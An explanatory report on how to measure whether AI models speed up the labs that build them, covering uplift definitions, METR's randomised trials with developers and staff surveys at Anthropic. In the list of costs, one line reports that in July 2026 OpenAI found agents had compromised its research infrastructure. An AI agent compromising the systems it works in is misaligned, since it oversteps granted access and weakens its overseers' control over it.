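# Measuring whether AI models help or hinder the labs that build them

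## Decide what counts as a net benefit

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, also use them to write code, run experiments, review changes and build safety tests. This internal use includes both publicly available and unreleased models. It has clearly increased the amount of work done, but it may not leave a lab better off, because errors, checking, computing and misplaced trust all reduce the benefit, and some of these losses are not recorded.

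By late 2026, labs used models in most stages of research. Coding agents are models that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May, they wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. A reviewer built on Claude, Anthropic's model, checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. OpenAI's researchers use agents so much to monitor training runs and troubleshoot experiments that one team stopped holding office hours for such problems. Models also help create and grade tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the growing role of synthetic data in AI research, and at Anthropic a Claude judge determines whether a Claude coding session succeeded. People still set the priorities and choose which results to pursue.

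OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output per human day. But OpenAI had measured running time, and an agent that spends eight hours on a wrong turn adds a full workday to the count. Showing whether the agents' activity produced a benefit requires a comparison.

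### The lab without the model

A model's net benefit to a lab is the difference between what the lab achieved with the model and what it would have achieved over the same period without it. Every method of measurement has to estimate this difference, because nobody can observe what the lab would have achieved without the model.

The obvious substitutes all have problems. Last year's lab had different staff and computers. For example, OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August 2026, but the company's computing supply had also grown significantly since 2025. Comparing heavy users of AI with light users risks a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks that enter a study differ from those that stay out. The heavy users may have been faster to begin with.

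An evaluator could instead randomly withhold AI from some of the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran such a study with open-source developers and had trouble recruiting because a growing share did not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore lost the developers who stood to benefit most from AI and the tasks where it would have helped most.

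Even a hypothetical comparison requires specifying what the lab would do without the model. Subtracting the agents' work from the total is too crude because, as Epoch AI points out in an analysis of OpenAI's engineers, people without AI would build less or build differently. A lab may also redirect its resources, as OpenAI did in August 2026 after restricting where its Astra model could run. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. That restriction limited research on a model rather than researchers' use of one, but a lab that lost its coding agents would presumably adapt too.

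The answer can depend heavily on how much computing power the imagined lab has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to a dispute over this. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration, but objects that faster researchers give a lab a strong reason to buy more computing for research. After accounting for that expansion, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

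An evaluator also has to specify which AI models the baseline excludes. In March 2026, Anthropic asked its staff to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI models. For a lab deciding whether to give staff a new model before release, the better baseline is work done with the previous model, and the gain over that is probably much smaller.

### Four measures of the same researcher

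People use "productivity" to mean at least four quantities, and an example with one hypothetical researcher shows how they differ. The numbers build on a worked example in METR's (2026) note on how AI changes the tasks people choose.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, writing documents that take an hour each and pull requests (proposed code changes) that take five hours each. The value of a week's work is the square root of the product of the two counts, so neither is worth much without the other. Without AI, the best split is 20 hours on each, which yields 20 documents and 4 pull requests. If a coding agent cuts the time for a pull request to one hour, the best split is still 20 hours on each, but it yields 20 documents and 20 pull requests.

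Speed uplift is how much faster a set of tasks gets done with AI, and in this example it depends on which week's tasks are measured. The old week's tasks took 40 hours and now take 24, a speed uplift of 1.67. The new week's tasks take 40 hours and would have taken 120 without AI, a speed uplift of 3.

Value uplift is how much more valuable the person's total work is with AI, allowing for changes in which tasks they choose. The week's value rises from √(20 × 4), about 8.9, to √(20 × 20), or 20, a value uplift of 2.24.

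The gain of 2.24 lies between 1.67 and 3 because measuring on the old tasks understates it and measuring on the new tasks overstates it. With AI, the researcher could do 1.67 times as much of everything in the old week, but can get more value by shifting towards the work that AI speeds up most. Doing the new week's tasks without AI would take 120 hours, but the researcher could match their value in about 89 by writing more documents and fewer pull requests. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives the same ordering for a person who divides limited time among any number of tasks to get the most value. The result assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task, and the ordering can reverse if they misjudge that.

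The gap between speed and value also appears in real survey answers. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median reported gain was threefold for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the question was worded. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that adds little value and that someone takes on only because AI has made it easy. METR (2026) also analyzed coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff and found time savings on assisted tasks of about 1.5 to 13 times, which it treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

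Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total useful output. It equals value uplift when people value only research progress. But METR's survey defined value as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable, which can include work that doesn't advance research, such as an attractive dashboard. Suppose 8 of the researcher's 20 pull requests build tools that colleagues like but that don't advance any experiment. If we count only the other 12, the week's research output is √(20 × 12), or about 15.5, and researcher uplift is 1.73.

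A large researcher uplift is a bigger claim than it sounds. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt gives one plain reading of the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported for its Mythos Preview model. On this reading, Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one without AI in which every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour without burning out. Nobody can make that swap either, but a manager can consider whether to accept it.

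R&D acceleration is the factor by which the lab's overall progress speeds up. It depends on computing power as well as staff, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa (2026) uses a rough formula of Greenblatt's in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stayed the same, an uplift of 1.73 for every researcher would make the lab about 1.35 times as fast, and doubling its pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are a guess, but any formula in which computing power matters gives an R&D acceleration smaller than the researcher uplift.

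So a speed-up of 3 and an acceleration of 1.35 can describe the same agent in the same week. Anthropic's figures from the first half of 2026 vary in a similar way. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, its research staff estimated their own output at about four times what it would have been without AI, and the system card for Mythos Preview described the effect on the overall pace of progress as "well short" of a doubling. These figures are compatible because they measure different quantities.

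### Gains and costs

Net benefit is the value AI adds to a lab's work minus every downside of using it, including errors that nobody catches. The most familiar gain is saved time. When an upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours, a task that would normally take two to three days. AI can also improve the quality of the work. Anthropic estimated in a retrospective analysis that automated review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public chat service.

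Some work would not be done at all without AI models. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The supervising engineer estimated that the job would have taken a human four years. Nobody was going to spend four years on it, so the benefit to count is the value of fewer errors to Anthropic and its customers, not four years of saved labour.

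The costs are more scattered:

- Computing. OpenAI's median researcher by agent use gets through more than $600 of it a day, at the prices outside customers pay. For the lab the real cost may be the experiments that those chips could have run.
- Checking. More than half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.
- Rework, when someone finds a fault and has to repair it or start again.
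- Escaped errors, the mistakes in AI-assisted work that review fails to catch. Overreliance, meaning more trust in AI output than its reliability warrants, makes them likelier.
- Incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service on which it trained models, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.
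- Lost skill. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

An evaluator has to avoid subtracting some of these items twice. If researcher uplift is measured as finished, useful work per week of staff time, it already accounts for hours spent on checking and rework, but usually not for computing, incidents or lost skill. Escaped errors are the hardest to count because, by definition, nobody has recorded them, and leaving them out overstates the benefit.

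They can also be decisive. The researcher in the example gains about 6.5 units of research output a week from AI. Suppose an escaped error ruins a result worth about 36 units, a month of work at the old pace. One such error every five or six weeks would cancel the whole gain, but any measure of uplift taken before anyone noticed the errors would show a large benefit.

### Better off at which level

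There are three separate questions: whether AI helps an individual, whether it helps the lab, and whether a faster lab is good for everyone else. Evidence on one settles little about the others.

If a researcher submits 20 pull requests a week instead of 4, and each takes half an hour to review, colleagues spend 10 hours a week reviewing them instead of 2. A study of the researcher alone would miss those 8 extra hours. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it. Studying one person can also miss benefits to others. For example, an engineer may spend a whole month on a repair that spares hundreds of colleagues a recurring failure.

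A lab can benefit from faster AI research without the public benefiting. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of this to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). That is good for Anthropic's business. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Similarly, Kahn reported that OpenAI described its faster research the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Whether the public benefits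 depends partly on whether safety research speeds up as much as other AI research.

### What each kind of evidence can estimate

No single source of evidence can establish net benefit at any of these levels, so an evaluator has to combine methods with different weaknesses. Surveys are easy to run, but METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, concluded that the report's staff survey was little help in judging the level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and the general difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Measures of a lab's overall progress come closest to what matters, but outsiders can rarely check them. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its October assessment.

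| Kind of evidence | What it can estimate | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiments | Speed uplift on a chosen set of tasks | People who refuse to work without AI, and the tasks they hold back |
| Staff surveys | Perceived speed or value uplift | Poor calibration of the answers |
| Records of use and output | Amount of AI activity; an upper limit on time saved | Whether the work was worth doing |
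| Research tests for models | What a model can do by itself | Work that is hard to score automatically |
| Economic models | Researcher uplift and R&D acceleration, inferred from coding output | Quality of the extra code; guessed parameters |
| Measures of overall progress | R&D acceleration | How much is due to AI and how much to computing power or staff |
| Review and incident records | Costs of checking, rework and incidents | Escaped errors |

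## Run a controlled experiment with and without AI

A randomised trial estimates what people would have done without AI by taking it away from part of their work at random. The work done with AI and the work done without it should then be about equally hard on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from AI.

Comparing people who chose AI with people who didn't can give a very different answer from a randomized experiment. In March 2026 Anthropic began recruiting social scientists for a study of Claude Code, its coding agent. Some had already adopted coding agents, and these early adopters posted 27% more papers than the others (Faisal, *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic then gave 400 of the others, chosen at random, two months of free access. After six months they had started 14% more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted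 more papers (Anthropic, *Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026), so much of the early adopters' lead was probably a selection effect.

### The procedure

METR has published the most detailed account of how to run such a trial on real work. Its participants were open-source developers, who maintain software whose code anyone can inspect and change. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed these steps:

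1. Each developer lists real tasks from their project before anyone knows which ones will get AI.
2. The developer forecasts how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip assigns each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". Developers can still choose not to use AI on an "AI allowed" task.
4. The developer does the work and records the time, including any corrections after a colleague's review. Screen recordings let the evaluator check the times and spot forbidden use of AI.
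5. The evaluator estimates the percentage change in time and its uncertainty.

Listing the tasks first keeps AI from changing what counts as a task. Developers with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into several, and either would look like extra output. The choice of measure matters a great deal. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes across studies of coding assistants.

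For the last step, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the data:

log T = a + b × A + d × log F + u

T is the time the task took. A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, a measure of difficulty, and u is the variation the other terms don't explain. The percentage change in time due to AI is exp(b) − 1. For a 95% interval, the evaluator takes b plus and minus 1.96 standard errors and converts both ends the same way.

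### Slower with the tools of early 2025

Earlier trials had mostly found gains. In a 2023 trial, developers with an AI assistant built a basic web server 56% faster. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) pooled three company trials covering 4,867 developers and found that those using an assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

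METR picked a setting where AI could help less. Its 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks that took about two hours each, 136 of them with AI allowed. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour.

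Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. In the equation, b is about 0.175, with a standard error of about 0.079. The speed uplift is 1/1.19, or 0.84.

Adjusting for task difficulty made a large difference to the estimated slowdown. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. The developers had expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks. A simple ratio of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

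The evidence for a slowdown is moderate. If AI had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would turn up about 3% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which this result would not meet. Detecting smaller effects takes much bigger trials. If task times varied as much as they did here, an evaluator would need about 1,100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% time saving at the usual 5% threshold. At two hours a task, that is more than a year of one person's work.

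### What the developers believed

Before the coin flips, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After weeks of using the tools in the study, they had barely changed their opinion, estimating that AI had cut their time by 20%. That estimate differed from the measured result by about 40 percentage points.

Outsiders' predictions were less accurate. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI labs, and offered to pay them for accuracy. On average, the economists predicted a 39% time saving and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

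The developers were better at judging which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of a third or more, and it slowed them most where they had forecast the least benefit. So staff impressions may be a reasonable guide to where AI helps, even when they are badly wrong about how much.

One small trial can't establish how common a gap this large is. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had collected beliefs and trial results from the same people on the same measure.

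### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is that the developers knew the code so well that AI had little to add, and they slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Another is that the projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI made odd changes in unrelated parts of the code.

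AI also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why a strange-looking line of code was needed for older software. It was unreliable too, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. On tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

The fifth explanation, overoptimism, helps explain why developers kept using a tool they were free to ignore. AI may also have made the work feel easier. Some developers said it did, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study, but the evidence on whether they were trading speed for ease was mixed.

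The evidence went against six other explanations for the slowdown. The developers mostly used the best models then available. The recordings showed them using AI on only 3 of 54 tasks where METR had forbidden it. Times taken from the recordings gave nearly the same slowdown as the developers' own records.

Ten explanations remained unclear, and lack of practice is the most natural one for critics to raise. Developers did not get noticeably faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to work roughly 25% faster with AI. But a second developer later told METR that they had more than 100 hours of experience, and adding that person's tasks brought the estimated speedup for experienced users down to about zero. Because each group had so few people, Becker and colleagues treat all these comparisons as suggestive.

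The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. Developers completed most of the tasks in February and March of that year, working with an assistant on one change at a time. As of late 2026, many developers hand whole tasks to several agents at once, and the result does not show how much those agents help.

### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools would change the result. It had 10 developers from the first study and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they do not trust the trial's results.

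| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Taken at face value, the later figures suggest modest savings, though both intervals include zero. METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards these data as very weak evidence of how much.

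The main problem was the selection effect described earlier, in which developers stayed out of the study or held back tasks to avoid working without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both behaviors more common. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand, saying "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI.

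Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take 10 hours each by hand. AI cuts four of them to 2 hours each and does nothing for the other six, so the total falls from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the trial, the remaining six take 10 hours each with or without AI, and the measured saving is zero. If the developer withholds only two of the four, the measured saving is 20%.

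The same example shows a subtler problem with the equation, which averages proportional changes across tasks. In a large trial with all ten tasks, it would give a saving of about 47%, because an 80% cut on four tasks sharply lowers the average. An evaluator who wants to know how many hours AI saves should also report the ratio of average times.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tries to estimate the bias from METR's published data. The time saving was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of the developers and half of the tasks were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, the overall saving would be about 20%.

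Even that could be too low, because nobody can check what the missing tasks looked like. The tasks that one developer guessed would take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI imply a 90% saving, far outside TFD's estimates, but developers' guesses in the first trial were wrong by a wide margin. METR expects the true benefit to be larger than its estimates, but notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias.

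Recording time was also difficult. If an agent works on a task for an hour while the developer spends 50 of those minutes on something else, the task takes 60 minutes by the clock but 10 minutes of the developer's attention. These two figures lead to very different estimates of how much time AI saves. Some participants also said that the quality of their work differed with AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the recorded hours did not always represent work of the same quality.

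These problems get worse as AI improves. The more time AI saves, the less willing people are to work without it, and the more an evaluator has to pay for each task that someone does by hand.

### Other designs

METR is considering several changes, each of which fixes some problems but creates others. A lab that wants to assess a new model could use the last design in the table.

| Design | What it repairs | What it worsens |
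|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the same fixed tasks | Participants cannot hold back the tasks that suit AI | The evaluator's choice of tasks shapes the result, and participants may not know the code |
| Randomise people instead of tasks | Nobody decides task by task what to submit, and the trial can measure a person's whole output | Heavy users of AI are more likely to refuse or quit, and the trial needs more people |
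| Run a short, intensive trial | More people will tolerate working without AI, and the evaluator can supervise them | It misses long projects, gradual learning and later repairs |
| Pay more | Some of the missing people and tasks return | It costs more and does nothing about timing parallel agents |
| Compare a new model with the previous one | Nobody has to work by hand | It measures only the gain from the new model |

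How an evaluator pays people matters as well as how much. METR paid by the hour because a bonus for each finished task could tempt developers to split tasks up or lower their standards.

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) combines several of these designs. It randomly assigned 6,806 employees of a large IT company in India to work for one day with no AI, a weaker AI or a stronger AI. The company removed everyone's existing AI tools without warning, and participants learned their group only when they logged in, so that people wouldn't stay away because they expected to work without AI. Everyone received the same 14 programming tasks, based on code that had never been online, and hidden tests scored their answers.

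Fixed tasks bring back the selection problem, with the evaluator rather than the developer withholding tasks. Bennett and colleagues dropped any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the written assignment. This keeps participants from scoring points by pasting in the question, but it also removes the tasks where AI would save the most time. A result from the remaining tasks would therefore probably understate the benefit on ordinary work.

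The trial also varied how participants learned what to build. Each participant received half of their tasks as precise specifications and half as transcripts of interviews with a colleague who did not write code. Bennett and colleagues expect AI to help less with the transcripts. This comparison is useful to a lab because working out what to build or test is often a large part of the job.

Anthropic's randomised trial with social scientists lasted six months, so it could count projects and papers, which trials of two-hour tasks cannot do. But the control group was free to use AI too. By the end, 34% of those given Claude Code used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering access, which is probably smaller than the effect of using an agent. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper. Faisal estimates that the number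 of papers changed by +3.5%, with an interval from −6.4% to +14.5%, which is consistent with either a worthwhile gain or a small loss.

None of these designs would detect problems that appear after the trial ends. Borg (2025) added a second phase to look for them. In the first phase, developers extended a web application with or without AI. In the second, developers new to the code each received one of those versions at random and changed it without AI. If AI-assisted code is harder to work with, the second group should take longer to change it. A lab could do the same with experiment code and ask the second group to find errors. Evaluators can also test what participants learned. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that AI help lowered comprehension scores in a randomised trial with 52 developers.

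### From open-source developers to lab staff

There are good reasons to think AI helps lab staff more than it helped METR's developers. Labs have newer models, including unreleased ones, and much larger computing budgets. In early 2025, models in Cursor typically generated no more than a few thousand tokens (pieces of text) at a time, far fewer than agents at labs now use. Lab staff also have far more practice with agents.

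Work at a lab also differs from the work in the study. Researchers write a lot of new code for a single experiment, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. A lab that is hiring quickly will have many people working on code they did not write. An average over all developers may also be the wrong figure for a lab, because a few people who gain a lot from AI could account for much of the progress.

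But the effect in labs could be small, because many senior staff are experts working on large systems they know well, which is where AI helped least in 2025. Small effects also occur outside open source. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reviewed earlier field experiments and found that some showed a significant rise in completed code changes and others showed no significant change.

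A trial of individual tasks can also overstate what the organisation gains. METR counted the developer's time but not the time of the colleague who reviewed the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding agents slowed reviews and led to more requests for revisions, so only part of the gain in coding reached the firms' software output. A lab with the same bottleneck in review would lose part of its gain in a similar way.

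The percentages from METR's trials therefore shouldn't be used to estimate a speedup or a slowdown at a lab. The gap between believed and measured time savings is more likely to apply to labs, because some of the experts who wrongly predicted a large saving worked at leading ones. Better tools may have made such beliefs more accurate since then, but a lab has to measure its actual savings to find out.

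A lab is well placed to run its own trial because it already has lists of pending work. An evaluator could draw tasks from them at random before anyone can hold some back. Assigning the new model to some tasks and the previous one to the rest would avoid most refusals, since staff would never have to work without AI. The evaluator should keep both model versions fixed, since an update halfway through would change what the trial measures. The evaluator should also count the unfinished tasks in each group in case staff drop the ones they dislike.

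The hardest problem inside a lab is that people share their work. A researcher assigned to the old model still benefits when a colleague uses the new one to fix a shared tool, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. The researcher may also lose time reviewing the colleague's extra code. Randomising whole teams reduces both effects, but a lab has far fewer teams than tasks, so the estimate becomes much less precise.

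## Ask the staff how much AI helps them

Labs rely on surveys mainly because the alternatives are slow. A randomised trial takes months and needs people who will work without AI, whereas a lab can question its research staff within days, even about a model it has not released. It can also ask them whether the extra work was worth doing, which it cannot learn by timing their tasks. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had also become too capable for most of its automated tests of research ability, so it judged what Claude Opus 4.6 could do mainly from a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

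The main weakness of surveys is that people misjudge how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down. METR notes that surveys have tended to show bigger gains than field experiments. But most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were better, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is exaggeration. Careful wording won't correct these misjudgments, but it can ensure that everyone answers the same question.

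### Wording the question

"How much more productive does AI make you?" leaves three things open: which tasks to think about, what to compare them with, and whether "productive" means faster or more valuable. METR's survey used three questions about value and one about speed. These are the main options, some of them from Greenblatt's Redwood Research article:

| Question | What it measures | Why it can mislead |
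|---|---|---|
| How much longer would last month's tasks have taken without AI? | Speed uplift on the tasks people choose now | It counts tasks that nobody would have done by hand |
| How much faster could you do the tasks you had before AI? | Speed uplift on the old tasks | It leaves out worthwhile new work |
| How many months would you need without AI to match last month's value? | Value uplift | People find value harder to judge than time |
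| How many copies of you, all without AI, would your team need instead? | Value uplift, expressed as extra staff | Several people lose time coordinating, so the number should be higher |
| What share of your work does AI do? | Degree of automation | Nobody can reliably convert it into an uplift |

The question should also cover the whole job. Suppose someone uses AI on tasks that used to fill a quarter of their week and now finishes them twice as fast. The speed uplift is 2 on those tasks but only 1.14 on the whole week. A respondent who thinks only of the tasks where they used AI will give the larger number.

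Speed overstates value most when AI makes a low-value task quick to do. Suppose a dashboard takes 20 hours to build by hand and 1 hour with AI, but is worth only 2 hours of the person's usual work. The speed uplift is 20, but the value uplift is 2, because one hour with AI produced as much value as two hours of usual work.

A few of these "Cadillac tasks", as METR calls them, can account for most of the speedup someone reports. If the person spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building four such dashboards, and AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, the week's tasks would have taken 36 + 80 = 116 hours by hand. That is a speed uplift of 2.9. But the week's output is worth only 36 + 8 = 44 hours of usual work, a value uplift of 1.1. If each dashboard were worth only half an hour of usual work, the value uplift would be 0.95, so the person could truthfully report working almost three times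 as fast while producing slightly less value than without AI.

METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys may have compared times for their current tasks in this way. If so, their answers overstate how much AI adds to research.

### What 349 technical workers reported

The respondents to METR's early 2026 survey included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but had used coding agents for only 7 months.

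Their median speed uplift was 3, higher than their median value uplift of 1.4 to 2, as in the dashboard example. METR had expected a wider gap.

METR also asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median respondent put their value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the developers in METR's first trial expected at about that time, but their measured speed uplift was 0.84, so people in different surveys can agree closely and still be wrong.

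METR used the three value questions to check whether people contradicted themselves. Someone who says they would need two months without AI to match last month's value should also say they would have produced about half that value in the month without AI. Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated, but these two questions gave noticeably different results. METR had also expected people to name more copies of themselves than months, because the copies would have to coordinate, but the answers did not clearly show this.

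METR then gave each respondent points for suspicious answers. For example, respondents got three points for claiming more experience with coding agents than with language-model tools in general, and one point for giving numbers of months and copies that differed threefold. METR discarded 10 of the original 359 respondents for having too many points. About a third of respondents had none. The most common fault was dividing working time into shares that added up to far more than 100%. The strictness of this filter does not affect most of the main results, but it can change the median speed answer.

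These checks can catch careless answers but not a mistake that someone makes consistently. METR therefore also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their estimated salary. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because Claude estimated the salaries from people's employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. Employees are also the wrong people to ask, since most of the value of their extra work goes to their employer.

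METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They knew that developers in the earlier trial had been overoptimistic, so they may have corrected their own estimates, or overcorrected them. Their work may also suit AI less well, or give them less freedom to switch to tasks that AI speeds up. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, a lab could get more cautious estimates from its staff by telling them about the trial first, though lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate.

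### Seven claims of a tenfold gain

Seven respondents reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions, and METR examined each case. Two had used AI for public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described results that did not fit METR's sense of what agents could do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or quantity rather than ten times the value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

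METR therefore confirmed none of the seven claims. But the highest answers in any survey are the most likely to be exaggerated, so these cases are weak evidence of whether the medians are too high. METR thinks medians of this size are plausible, but suspects that respondents would have given lower numbers if they had thought about the questions longer.

METR's recruitment method is another reason for caution. It found participants through the code-sharing site GitHub, academic directories, social media, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI or have thought about it more than most. METR paid about 70% of participants, $200 each on average, which probably brought in some people with no strong interest in the subject, but the response rate is still too low to treat the sample as representative.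 The results also describe a broad mix of technical workers rather than lab staff, and METR would like to see a similar survey inside the major AI companies.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

The most detailed survey from inside a lab is from August 2025, when Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work and believed it made them 50% more productive. They recalled that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and it had made them 20% more productive.

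Staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. If both shares refer to working time, that is about 16% of all their work. Some of this extra work was nice-to-have tools such as dashboards, for which measuring speed would be badly misleading. But some was testing, documentation or exploratory research, which could be worth more than the work it replaced.

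Most people reported saving time on the kinds of task where they used Claude, but some reported spending much more time on them. Interviews helped explain why. Some people had to debug and clean up code that they had not written and did not fully understand. Others were testing more thoroughly, or persisting with tasks they would previously have abandoned. Hours alone therefore don't show whether extra time was wasted or led to better work. More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, mostly because they still needed to check what Claude produced.

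Anthropic got 68 of the 132 responses by posting the survey on internal messaging channels. The other 64 came from messages to 207 people across 20 teams, a response rate of 31%. People with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to reply. The survey was not anonymous, so employees may have been reluctant to criticise their employer's main product. The comparison with a year earlier also relied on their memory.

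Anthropic also began running much smaller surveys for its system cards, the documents it publishes about the abilities and risks of new models. The survey for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, had 16 respondents. Their estimates ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. One answer can change the mean a lot in a group this small, and without the 700% estimate it would be about 115%.

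The fourfold gain that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams. Anthropic asked only about the kinds of project respondents would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the most obvious Cadillac tasks. But it asked about output rather than value, and a researcher who runs four times as many experiments on the same project may not learn four times as much.

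Anthropic first published this result in April, in the system card for Mythos Preview, describing the answers as widely spread with a geometric mean of about 4. (A geometric mean multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root, so a few very high answers raise it less than they would raise an ordinary average.) Greenblatt objected that readers couldn't tell what Anthropic had asked, how long people had spent answering or how seriously the company took the figure. Anthropic later gave more details in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

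Anthropic expected that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower", but did not say by how much. It said many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about exactly what the question meant, and it cited METR's evidence that developers overestimate their gains. It still found a gain of several times plausible for a significant fraction of its technical staff.

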